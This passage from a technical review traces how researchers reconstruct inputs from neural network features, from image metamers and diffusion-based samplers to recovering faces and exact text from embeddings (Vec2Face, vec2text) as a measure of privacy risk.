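However, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that adversarial training reduces the information a network uses about its input. They measure "effective information", which is the information that survives noise in the network's weights. The noise imitates the randomness of training. They argue that any detail the noise wipes out cannot matter much to the classifier, even if the exact features still contain it.

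Their argument starts from sensitivity. The largest effect that a small change of length ε can have on the features is about

ε²λ/2,

where λ is the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training lowers λ. When the features respond less to changes in the image, the same amount of noise hides more of those changes.

This need not contradict the better reconstructions. In the zebra example, reducing the weight of the invisible pattern from 50 to 0.1 removes a lot of information about n but makes the stripes easier to recover. A robust network can therefore retain less information in total but more about what people see. Terzi and colleagues also found that robust features were more useful than standard ones for new tasks that differed enough from the original, which suggests that robust features retain details the original task did not need.

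They also improved the search itself. Adding noise to the network's weights once during the inversion made it faster and produced better pictures. The quality of a reconstruction therefore depends partly on how well the search works, even for robust networks.

### Metamers

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. For example, two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can appear as the same yellow. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same features as a natural one at a chosen layer, so it is an approximate pre-image. If the network discards the same information as people do, people should be able to recognize its metamers.

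Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph and layer, they started from noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent without an image prior.

They accepted a metamer only if it passed two tests. The network had to put it in the same category as the original, and its features had to match the original's more closely, on three measures, than the features of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. Earlier visualizations were open to the objection that a strange picture might just be the result of a failed search, and these tests rule that out.

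Each participant saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so people could not recognize a metamer from having seen the original. Each experiment had about 20 participants, who recognized nearly 90% or more of the unaltered photographs.

Metamers from the early layers looked almost the same as the originals. People recognized metamers less accurately with each later layer, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last layers of standard networks. Many of the metamers from these last layers looked like noise. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently suggest some other object.

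The result held for ten networks trained to classify, five of which had larger training sets. It also held for self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels by giving similar features to different crops of the same image. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help. Similarly, people could no longer understand the sounds that matched the late layers of two networks that recognize spoken words.

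Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognize, though those from late layers were still harder than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

Feather and colleagues also measured how much the hand-written prior of 2014 contributes. They added Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to the search on a standard AlexNet, with a stronger smoothness penalty for deeper layers, as in the original work. People recognized more of the images than without the penalties, but fewer than with an adversarially trained network and no prior. As in 2014, the penalties made the features match less well. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of the 400 images for the first layer passed the tests.

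Resisting adversarial attacks does not by itself make a network's metamers recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted attacks and how recognizable its metamers were. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. One blurs its features slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns like those Zeiler and Fergus had seen in the second layer. The other has a first stage that imitates the visual cortex. The metamers of the version that blurs its features were much easier to recognize, mainly in the middle layers.

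Features can retain an object even when their metamer is unrecognizable. Teterwak and colleagues used a trained decoder to recover recognizable objects from the logits of a standard ResNet, although metamers from the last layers of such networks look like noise. The search that produces metamers can return unnatural images that match the features, and the decoder avoids such matches. The metamers show that the network does not distinguish these unnatural images from photographs, though people can easily tell them apart.

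Feather and colleagues note that the test's search may find certain kinds of metamers more often than others, which could affect comparisons between networks. They also note that passing the test proves little, since a network that simply copied its input would pass.

### Do networks ignore the same things?

Feather and colleagues tested whether different classifiers ignore the same things by giving each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of different vision networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers.

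They conclude that each standard network has invariances of its own that the task does not require and other networks do not share. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these rather than replace them with other peculiar invariances, because it makes the metamers easier for other networks to recognize.

This suggests that matching several networks at once should give better pictures, because an image that exploits the peculiarities of one network would not match the others. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their search takes ten steps to match one network's features, then ten for the next network's, and keeps cycling through the group for 40,000 steps. They took the features from layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

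All the groups produced recognizable images for the early layers. For the late ones, a group of four standard convolutional networks still did, but a single convolutional network did not. Groups of standard vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, produced neither natural nor recognizable images. Groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking images, but these scored poorly on recognition.

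Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other classifiers instead of people. Feather and colleagues had found that classifiers and people usually agree, but had not shown this for images made to match several networks at once. The additional networks also act as a kind of image prior, since matching them rules out many unnatural images that would match a single network. A recognizable object in such an image may therefore depend on features from any of the networks, so it does not show what one of them retains by itself.

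## From 2020: sampling many reconstructions and inverting newer encoders

Several reconstructions from the same features can reveal an invariance, provided that the method samples natural images in proportion to how likely they are given those features. The features don't determine anything that varies between samples, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A single reconstruction would show the dog facing one way, even if the other were equally likely.

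The number of samples also matters. If the dog is equally likely to face either way, the chance that seven samples all agree is 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%. But if the dog faces left in 90% of the natural images with these features, all seven samples will show it facing left 48% of the time, and they won't reveal the invariance.

From 2020, researchers built models meant to sample the whole range of natural pre-images. The 2014 searches had also produced several reconstructions, but those depended on where each search got stuck.

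### A model of what the features leave out

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, treated the missing information as a separate set of numbers, v. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image x into a short code E(x) and turns the code back into an image. The code contains both what the network under study keeps, z = Φ(x), and what it discards. An invertible network t then removes the part that z already explains:

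v = t(E(x) | z).

Its training minimizes

½‖v‖² − log |det ∇t|,

which makes v follow a standard normal distribution that does not depend on z. The first term pulls v towards zero, and the second stops t from simply shrinking everything.

Suppose the code is a pair (a, b), the network keeps only a, and b usually differs from a by about 2. If t computes v = (b − a)/s, the average loss is 2/s² + log s, which is lowest when s = 2, the typical difference between a and b. To sample an image for a = 5, the method draws a random v and inverts t to get b = 5 + 2v. If v = 0.5, then b = 6, and if v = −1, then b = 3. The autoencoder's decoder then turns each code into an image.

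For AlexNet, these pictures looked about equally natural at every depth. Their FID, which measures how far a group of images differs from real photographs, rose only from 23.6 at CONV5 to 27.4 at the class probabilities. For Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder, it rose from 25.2 to 352.6 between the same layers. With a good sampler, then, the variation between the pictures indicates how much a layer has lost, and their quality no longer does.

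Rombach and colleagues measured that variation in FaceNet, a face recognition network, by drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation grew roughly exponentially with depth. The direction of the head varied increasingly, as it should in a network that identifies people from any angle, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. In a separate test, they edited one property of a face at a time and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Changing the glasses or gender had especially large effects, so FaceNet may fail to recognize someone who has just put on glasses.

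They also sampled from the layer before the logits of a ResNet-50. When the input was only a patch of texture, the samples were complete images of the corresponding class. The image prior supplied the rest of the animal, but the result implies that the classifier's features for the patch closely resemble those for the whole animal. With a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with altered textures, the samples matched the input's shape rather than its texture, even when the input was a sketch.

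The autoencoder compressed images of 128 × 128 pixels into 128 numbers, so these samples cannot correctly show any fine detail that the features contain but that is lost in that compression.

### Backbones and projectors

Many self-supervised encoders, which need no class labels, learn to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. The changes include cropping, removing colour and adjusting brightness. Researchers often assumed that the features were invariant to these changes.

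Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) tested this in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Their model also received the features at every step. Different starting noise gave different images for the same features.

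The encoders consist of a backbone, here a ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector, which processes them further. The training objective applies only to the projector's output, but users usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's features work better for other tasks.

The samples suggest why: those from the backbone differed little, with even the animal's pose and size staying the same, while those from the projector kept the general subject but varied much more in everything else. A simple classifier correctly labeled 69% to 75% of ImageNet photographs using the backbone's features and 61% to 65% using the projector's.

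Bordes and colleagues then altered the input photograph and checked whether the samples changed to match. This is a stronger test than looking for details that stay the same across samples, since a detail can stay the same just because the diffusion model always generates it that way.

| Change to the photograph | Backbone samples | Projector samples |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | Follow | Follow |
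| Colour removed | Follow | Do not follow |
| Colours of the background | Follow | Do not follow |

The backbone was therefore not invariant to several of the changes used in its training, although it seemed insensitive to vertical shifts. Most of the invariance arose in the projector.

For comparison, they sampled from a ResNet-50 trained with class labels. Its features constrained the background and the object's appearance much less. After a small adversarial change to a photograph of a dog, its samples showed a lion, while those from the self-supervised backbones still showed dogs.

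To check that the samples matched the features, the researchers fed the samples back into the encoder and looked for the closest of 50,000 photographs. For three of the four self-supervised encoders, the closest was almost always the original. For the network trained with labels, the original ranked between fifth and sixth on average. Some of the variation in that network's samples may therefore come from the diffusion model's error instead of a true invariance.

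Every trained sampler also has to learn the range of images that could share the same features from photographs whose features are only similar. If the sampler fails to extract a detail that the features contain, that detail will vary between samples as though the vision network had discarded it.

### Inverting CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that the embedding of an image is close to that of its caption. To label an image, a user compares its embedding with those of several phrases and chooses the phrase with the closest embedding.

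OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 includes a diffusion model that inverts CLIP's image embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, used it to study what the embeddings contain. Variations on a surrealist painting kept the clock and the style, and variations on a logo kept its overlapping strokes and colour gradients, while shapes and orientations changed.

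Some of what stayed the same across the variations may not have come from CLIP. Ramesh and colleagues made each variation from the embedding and a noise pattern calculated from the original image. The noise pattern holds everything the embedding lacks, so the two together reproduce the image when no extra randomness is added. Like DeconvNet's switches, the noise pattern carries information from the original image into the reconstruction. Adding randomness weakens its influence, so only what stays the same under a lot of randomness is good evidence about the embedding.

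The result was clearer for a photo of a Granny Smith apple with a label reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, but the decoder still usually produced apples and never produced an iPod. The embedding therefore contained information about the apple, even though comparing it with the two phrases barely revealed it. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox had similarly found that reconstructions from AlexNet's logits changed little after they removed the five highest scores.

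CLIP's embeddings had 1,024 numbers, but 319 combinations of them preserved nearly all the information. Ramesh and colleagues decoded images from more and more of these combinations, starting with those that varied most. Images decoded from the first few showed the general kind of scene, such as food and perhaps a container, and adding later ones turned these into tomatoes and a bottle.

The reconstructions often confused which property belonged to which object, for example by swapping the colours of two objects or getting their relative sizes wrong. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the embedding does not explicitly record which properties belong to which object. The decoder could also cause these errors, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

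### As many numbers as pixels

CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from the others. The network does no pooling, so the grid of tokens stays the same size throughout.

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that the base-size CLIP encoder outputs as many numbers as it takes in. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the encoder turns it into 14 × 14 tokens of 768 numbers each, which is also 150,528. AlexNet's last pooling step leaves only 9,216 numbers, so it must give some different inputs the same features. CLIP's last layer has room for the whole image, so only an experiment can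 show how much of the image it retains.

They trained a decoder for each of a range of encoders, minimizing squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs from COCO. The decoder had four transformer layers, followed by layers that enlarged the grid. They scaled each token to length 1 before passing it to the decoder, which discarded the token's original length but prevented a few extremely large values from disrupting training. To score a reconstruction, they compared its embedding with the original image's, using CLIP and then SigLIP2 to compute the embeddings.

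Their main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of images, and produce consistent features for different views of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2's features were better at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, and by both measures. The two encoders were also trained on different subsets of the same web data, one English and one multilingual, but the added image tasks are the more likely cause of the improvement.

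The wider ranking is harder to interpret. The encoders with better reconstructions included InternViT with images of 448 pixels, SigLIP2 with 512 and SAM with 1,024. InternViT encodes images for a language model, and SAM outlines objects. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that larger inputs and training on image tasks both improve reconstruction. But SAM's features contain about 3.1 million numbers, 21 times as many as those of the base-size CLIP, so its position is weak evidence about the effect of its training. The scores also measure agreement between embeddings, which can be high even when fine details are wrong.

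### Changing colours by rotating the features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also looked for the way the encoders store colour. They swapped the red and blue values of 1,024 photographs and recorded the features before and after, f and f*. They then found the matrix Q that minimizes

Σ ‖Qf − f*‖²

over all tokens, requiring Q to be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Since swapping the colours twice restores the photograph, they also required QQ = I.

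In a toy encoder whose tokens are (brightness, red minus blue), the matrix Q would leave brightness unchanged and reverse the sign of red minus blue. The matrix for SigLIP2 similarly kept some directions in the 768-dimensional space and reversed others, and it did the same at every position in the image.

When they applied Q to the features of new photographs and decoded the result, the pictures had red and blue swapped and were almost identical to reconstructions from photographs whose red and blue pixel values had been swapped. The decoder had learned only from ordinary photographs, so its prior cannot explain the new colours. This is the same kind of evidence as the blue apple of 2015, but the test covers the whole image and does not depend on a change of class.

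Another matrix reduced the amount of blue by a tenth, and applying it repeatedly removed more. A third matrix turned the features of grey photographs into those of coloured ones. It coloured skin, grass and sky well, but was reliable only for things that usually have one colour. As with the green lawns of 2015, the added colour came from what is usual in other photographs, but this time a single matrix stored this information.

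### Frozen features for image generators

Image generators gave researchers a practical reason to invert encoders. Many generators produce a compact code, which a decoder turns into a picture. The usual code came from SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained only to reproduce images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced this code with the features of existing encoders. They left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained only a decoder. Its loss combined pixel error, LPIPS and a discriminator, much like the three-part loss of 2016.

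| Encoder | FID of the reconstructions | Accuracy of a simple classifier on the features |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

MAE learned by filling in hidden patches of images, and DINOv2 is a self-supervised encoder. All three beat SD-VAE on FID, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that features trained for meaning are also good for reconstruction.

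PSNR measures how closely each reconstruction matches its own original, which FID does not. *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) lists both scores. Zheng and colleagues' method had a slightly better FID than SD-VAE (0.59 against 0.62), but its PSNR was 18.94 against 26.04, which is about five times the squared error. Its pictures were as realistic as SD-VAE's but much less accurate. Some of the realism came from the decoder, since a larger decoder improved the FID from 0.58 to 0.49 with the same DINOv2 features.

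Much of the missing detail was still present in earlier layers. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, added the features of the last K layers together,

x = z_{L−K+1} + … + z_L,

where L is the number of layers, and reconstruction improved greatly without any change to the encoder. *DecQ* (2026) collected detail from the intermediate layers of DINOv2 in eight extra tokens, which raised the PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76. *HiRAE* (2026) learned how to combine all the layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and reached 26.38, compared with 22.67 for the method of Singh and colleagues. It also trained the decoder jointly with the combination, so not all of that gain need come from the earlier layers.

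The transformer layers do not necessarily lose this detail. *UniSpace* (2026) replaced SigLIP2's first step, which turns patches into tokens, with a random one and left all later layers unchanged. The PSNR at the last layer rose from 20.96 to 24.66, but the features became useless for recognition. How much detail reaches the last layer therefore depends on how the first step encodes it, and the encoding that suits recognition preserves less.

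*IDEAL* (2026) describes the deep features of such encoders as relatively insensitive to colour and texture. This is compatible with the successful colour swaps, because features can respond weakly to colour and still record it.

### Flow matching without the network's weights

In November 2026, Perera and colleagues tested one inversion method on five networks. The method needs no access to a network's weights or gradients. They ran 68,410 ImageNet photographs through each network, kept the pairs of images and features, and did not use the network again during training.

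The method works on the compact codes of an autoencoder. One model predicts the average code μ(f) of the images with features f. A second predicts how the codes of those images spread around the average, in the form of a matrix A. A starting point is then

z₀ = μ(f) + Aε,

where ε is random noise. The matrix lets neighbouring values vary together. If an edge might be slightly further left, for example, all the values along it should change at once, and independent noise would give only speckle.

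A third model moves the starting point to the code of a realistic image. During training, it sees points on the straight line between z₀ and the true code z₁,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁,

and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from z_t, t and the features. This is called flow matching. Many lines pass through the same point, so the model learns their average direction. One large step therefore leads to roughly the average image, while twenty small steps let the sample settle on one particular image.

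ConvNeXt and Swin learned to classify images, DINOv3 learned through self-supervision, and SigLIP2 and PE learned from images paired with text. In the table, the CLIP column gives the percentage of recovered images that CLIP classified the same way as the originals. The segmentation column scores, out of 100, how closely the object outlines a model produced for the recovered images matched those it produced for the originals.

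| Network | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | CLIP agreement | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 80.6% | 65.9 |
| Swin | 21.27 | 0.159 | 3.88 | 81.4% | 69.1 |
| DINOv3 | 20.57 | 0.193 | 4.49 | 79.7% | 64.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 20.20 | 0.197 | 4.98 | 79.3% | 67.2 |
| PE | 21.81 | 0.154 | 3.86 | 81.2% | 67.1 |

Other vision models largely repeated their own outputs, although they had never received features from these networks. A model that answered questions about the pictures scored between 72% and 75%. The closest rival method was only slightly behind on CLIP agreement, with 79.1% on ConvNeXt.

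The third model started as Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on a very large number of images, so its image prior is strong. The prior alone cannot explain the agreement, because the information about what the original showed comes from the features. But the prior does make the content easier for other models to use. With one step instead of twenty, the ConvNeXt pictures were closer to the originals in pixels, yet the segmentation score was only 38.2.

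Heavily compressing the features lowered ConvNeXt's own accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points. After training on the compressed features, the method still made fairly realistic pictures, with an FID of 10.28, but the segmentation score fell from 65.9 to 37.7. A viewer who saw only the pictures could easily miss how much more of their content came from the generator instead of the features.

The method requires features that keep the image's layout, so it does not apply to a single embedding such as the one DALL·E 2 inverts.

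### Which AlexNet results still hold

In AlexNet, reconstructions became less accurate with depth. Newer networks show the same trend, but how quickly accuracy falls depends heavily on the architecture. Rathjens and colleagues trained decoders for four transformer-based networks to minimize pixel error, using COCO photographs for the object detector DETR and ImageNet for the others.

| Network and stage | PSNR |
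|---|---|
| DeiT III, last layer | 24.0 |
| ViT, last layer | 22.2 |
| Swin, first stage | 44.3 |
| Swin, last stage | 18.2 |
| DETR, after its convolutional backbone | 17.8 |
| DETR, after its transformer encoder | 14.1 |
| DETR, predictions | 12.0 |

Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages, and DETR begins with a convolutional ResNet-50. ViT and DeiT III, which keep the full grid of tokens, retain much more detail at the end of the network.

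ViT also keeps information at its original position in the image. When Rathjens and colleagues replaced a fifth of its tokens with noise before the transformer layers, only the matching patches of the final reconstruction were damaged. In DETR, the surrounding tokens and the decoder filled the gaps with plausible content. ViT classifies an image from one additional token, so the image tokens may hardly need to change. After further training with self-attention between image tokens switched off, ViT still classified about 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

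Rathjens and colleagues then looked for the cause of DETR's greater losses. DeiT III was trained on far fewer images than ViT but kept just as much detail, so the amount of training data was probably not responsible. Reconstructions from a version of DETR trained to classify still showed objects as typical examples of their kind, so the task is also an unlikely cause. Removing the later blocks of the convolutional backbone made the reconstructed colours and shapes more faithful. The researchers call the backbone a major cause, though not necessarily the only one.

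Convolution does not always have this effect. The flow-matching method recovered images from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, about as accurately as from DINOv3, a transformer.

Colour survives in the last layers of AlexNet, ViT and SigLIP2, but not in the later stages of DETR. The finding that the training objective affects how much a network retains holds more widely. AlexNet kept less of an image than an autoencoder of the same design, and SigLIP kept less than SigLIP2.

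AlexNet's sharpest loss came at FC6, where a grid of features becomes a single list. Most newer encoders have no such step before their last layer of tokens, and their reconstructions show no comparable drop. The loss reappears when a network summarizes the whole image in one vector. Reconstructions from CLIP's embedding preserved the objects and style but put colours on the wrong objects, and those from the projectors of self-supervised encoders preserved the subject but not its pose.

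## 2020 to 2026: from images to text embeddings

Companies store faces, documents and messages as embeddings, single vectors that make it quick to find similar items. If somebody can turn such a vector back into the face or message, a leaked vector exposes the original. From 2014 onwards, researchers had reconstructed images mostly to find out what networks retain, although Weinzaepfel and colleagues were already concerned about privacy in 2011. From 2020, researchers used similar methods on text embeddings to measure the risk, and by 2023 they could recover many short passages word for word.

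### A typical face or a particular one

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart published model inversion attacks, which use a classifier's gradients to build an input for a chosen class. Song and Raghunathan note in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) that the result is often a typical member of the class. For a classifier that sorts faces by gender, it might be an average of many women's faces.

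No method could recover a particular photograph from the label "woman" alone, since every photograph of a woman has that label. The attack is more intrusive when each class is one person, because a typical image of the class then shows that person, but it still works only on people in the classifier's training data. An embedding has neither limit, because it can differ from one photograph to the next and a recognition system computes one for any face, even if the person was not in its training data.

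In *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016) inverted FaceNet, which turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, in order to generate images. They used a feature-matching search with a total variation penalty, as in 2014, and added a "guiding" face whose features in the middle layers the result also had to resemble. They meant the guiding face to supply the pose and expression, and the embedding to supply the identity. But when the two faces differed in gender or nationality, the result could look like the guiding face with a few of the target's facial features. A stronger total variation penalty made the faces more recognizable, even though their embeddings were further from the target embedding.

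Zhmoginov and Sandler also trained a network to produce the face in one pass. It learned to minimize the same objective as the search, so nothing in its training rewarded it for reproducing the original photograph.

Duong, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Vec2Face*, had only black-box access to the recognition system, meaning they could submit images and read the embeddings but could not see the weights. They first trained a substitute network to imitate the system so that they could compute gradients. Then they trained a generator to turn a 512-number embedding into a face, using about 490,000 photographs of some 10,000 people, none of whom appeared in the tests. Random numbers determined what the embedding did not specify, such as pose and lighting.

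Each test replaced one of two photographs of the same person with its reconstruction and checked whether the system still matched the pair. On LFW, a standard collection, accuracy was 99.13%, compared with 99.78% for real photographs. On a harder collection, it was 89.03%, compared with 97.1%.

The other photograph in each pair was a different picture of the same person, so the test measures whether the identity survived, not whether the method recovered the original photograph. The generator had also been trained to satisfy the system that judged it, so people might find the faces less convincing. But identity is the most sensitive information in a face embedding, so losing the pose does not protect the person's privacy.

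### Words without their order

A phone can compute the embedding of a message and send only the vector to a company's server, which seems more private than sending the text. Song and Raghunathan tested how many of the words they could recover from such vectors, using 100,000 sentences from books.

Their first method was a feature-matching search. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot change "cat" slightly. Song and Raghunathan therefore put a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each position,

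v̂ = Σ_w p_w v_w,

where v_w is the vector for word w and the weights p_w add up to 1. The search adjusts the weights until the embedding matches the target, then picks the word with the largest weight.

This search worked fairly well on two small encoders but failed on BERT and ALBERT, which have 12 layers. Song and Raghunathan suggest that it found synonyms or related words instead of the originals. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates the average of a sentence's word vectors from its embedding, and searched for a few words whose vectors had that average. They also trained a decoder that predicts the words from the embedding without access to the encoder's weights.

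The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of words the method produced that were in the sentence with the share of the sentence's words that the method recovered. A perfect score is 100.

| Encoder | Direct search | Search through word vectors | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 56.7 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-layer transformer | 35.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 0.9 | 49.7 | 59.8 |
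| ALBERT | 3.1 | 62.3 | 74.3 |

The failed searches on BERT and ALBERT therefore did not mean that the words were gone. Similarly, the 2015 decoder recovered colour from AlexNet's features after the 2014 search had failed to do so.

Training the decoder on Wikipedia instead of books lowered its scores by only 2 to 4.5 points, though the Wikipedia training set had four times as many sentences. The small drop makes it unlikely that the decoder was mainly guessing words common in novels.

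All these methods recover a set of words without their order, so the correct answer is the same for "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) generated whole sentences by giving the embedding to a language model as if it were the first word of a text, and training the model to write out the rest. The sentences were coherent and similar in meaning to the originals.

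### The debt to the image work

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the exact text from its embedding. They were concerned about vector databases, which many companies use to find relevant documents for a language model. The company running the database often receives only the embeddings, so customers may assume it cannot read the documents.

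The paper's introduction cites the 2014 search and the 2015 decoder as evidence that researchers can approximate a network's inverse. The paper later cites two studies from 2021, Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions from logits and Bordes and colleagues' diffusion samples. It also cites *Vec2Face* as an example of privacy leakage, although Duong and colleagues had presented their method as a solution to a technical problem. In a 2024 essay for The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Morris reviewed the image results and then asked of inversion, "why can't it work for text?"

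Morris and colleagues describe the earlier text work as recovering bags of words from shallow networks. That is true of two of the encoders Song and Raghunathan used, but they also used BERT and ALBERT, which are not shallow.

### A guess and its corrections

Their method, vec2text, looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) points in the same direction as the target e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e).

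The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so vec2text makes a guess and improves it:

1. A trained model reads the target embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The program sends the guess to the embedding model and receives its embedding, ê.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
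4. The program repeats the last two steps, up to 50 times.

Both models started from T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and each has about 235 million weights. A small network turns each of the three vectors into 16 artificial words, so that T5 can read them alongside the real ones. The corrector learned by trying to produce the true text from each of the first model's wrong guesses.

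Morris and colleagues trained one version on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is about 25 words. The embeddings came from GTR-base, an open model that outputs 768 numbers for each passage. BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share.

| Method | BLEU | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder for sets of words (2020) | 0.3 | 0% |
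| Earlier decoder for whole sentences | 1.0 | 0% |
| Vec2text, first guess | 31.9 | 0% |
| After 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| After 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% |
| After 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with a wider search | 97.3 | 92.0% |

BLEU depends on word order, so it is an unfair measure of the first method, which was not designed to recover it. The wider search in the last row is beam search, which generates several corrections of each candidate text at each step and keeps the several whose embeddings are closest to the target. It recovered 92% of the texts, while 50 corrections of a single guess recovered only 40.6%.

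One example was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the name right but gave his birth date as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen. The third version was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly. The cosine similarity rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and then to 1.00.

Vec2text combines two methods that were rivals in the image work, the trained decoder and the feature-matching search. A trained decoder produces a first guess, as in 2015, and a corrector then revises the text to bring its embedding closer to the target, much as the 2014 search matched features. The 2014 search followed gradients, but a commercial embedding service returns only the vector, so the corrector has to learn which changes to a text will bring the two embeddings closer. The language model acts as a learned prior, like the discriminator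 of 2016.

If 1954 and 1974 are equally likely, a language model outputs one of them, whereas a decoder trained on pixel error would blur the two together. A wrong year looks as convincing as the right one, so the first guess has the same weakness as the realistic reconstructions of 2016. Here, though, comparing the guess's embedding with that of the original text can reveal the mistake.

Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that never received the embedding of its own guess, so it could not compare that embedding with the target embedding. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the corrector that could make the comparison.

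### Why an exact answer is possible

A near-perfect feature match is much better evidence of an accurate reconstruction for text than for images. In the 2014 search, an image whose logits matched those of a flamingo picture could still show three flamingos. Morris and colleagues compared cosine similarity with BLEU for 1,000 text reconstructions and found very few with a high cosine similarity but a low BLEU score.

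Text is discrete, which removes many false matches. An image search can add faint patterns that go unnoticed, but the smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a token.

A short text also contains little information compared with its embedding. Morris points out in the essay that GTR-base's 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, take up 24,576 bits. If the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, each token needs at most 15 bits, so 32 tokens need at most 480 bits, about a fiftieth of what the vector can hold. In AlexNet, the image takes up more bits than its features. Its 154,587 pixel values, at 8 bits each, take up about 1.2 million bits, while the 4,096 numbers of FC6 can hold only about 131,000.

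Even if an embedding has enough room to keep texts apart, the encoder might not use it to do so. A network with many ReLU layers can retain all the information in its input, because pairs of ReLUs can preserve it, although Morris argues otherwise in the essay. The encoder also only has to give different short texts different embeddings, and Morris reports that no two texts had the same embedding in the experiments.

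However, earlier studies had found texts with similar embeddings but no words in common, much like the 2011 images with added noise that had nearly the same descriptors. Morris and colleagues saw no sign that such texts caused problems for vec2text, which starts from ordinary language and may never produce them.

The starting point hardly mattered. After 20 steps, the corrector recovered 51.6% of the texts exactly when it started from the first model's guess, 50.0% when it started from random tokens, and 49.8% when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times. The image searches had returned a different picture for each random start, but for many of these passages the embedding determines the wording.

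Vec2text recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens from their embeddings by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and reconstructed texts was 0.99 in both cases, so a similarity of 0.99 is not enough to confirm that a long text was recovered correctly.

### Names, passwords and the language model's share

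Much of the wording in a fluent reconstruction may come from the language model. Names are a better test, because grammar and context rarely determine them. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. From embeddings of the first 32 tokens of each note, vec2text recovered 89.2% of the full names, while its first guess alone recovered 10.8%. A language model could not have predicted which invented name was in which note, so that information must have come from the embeddings.

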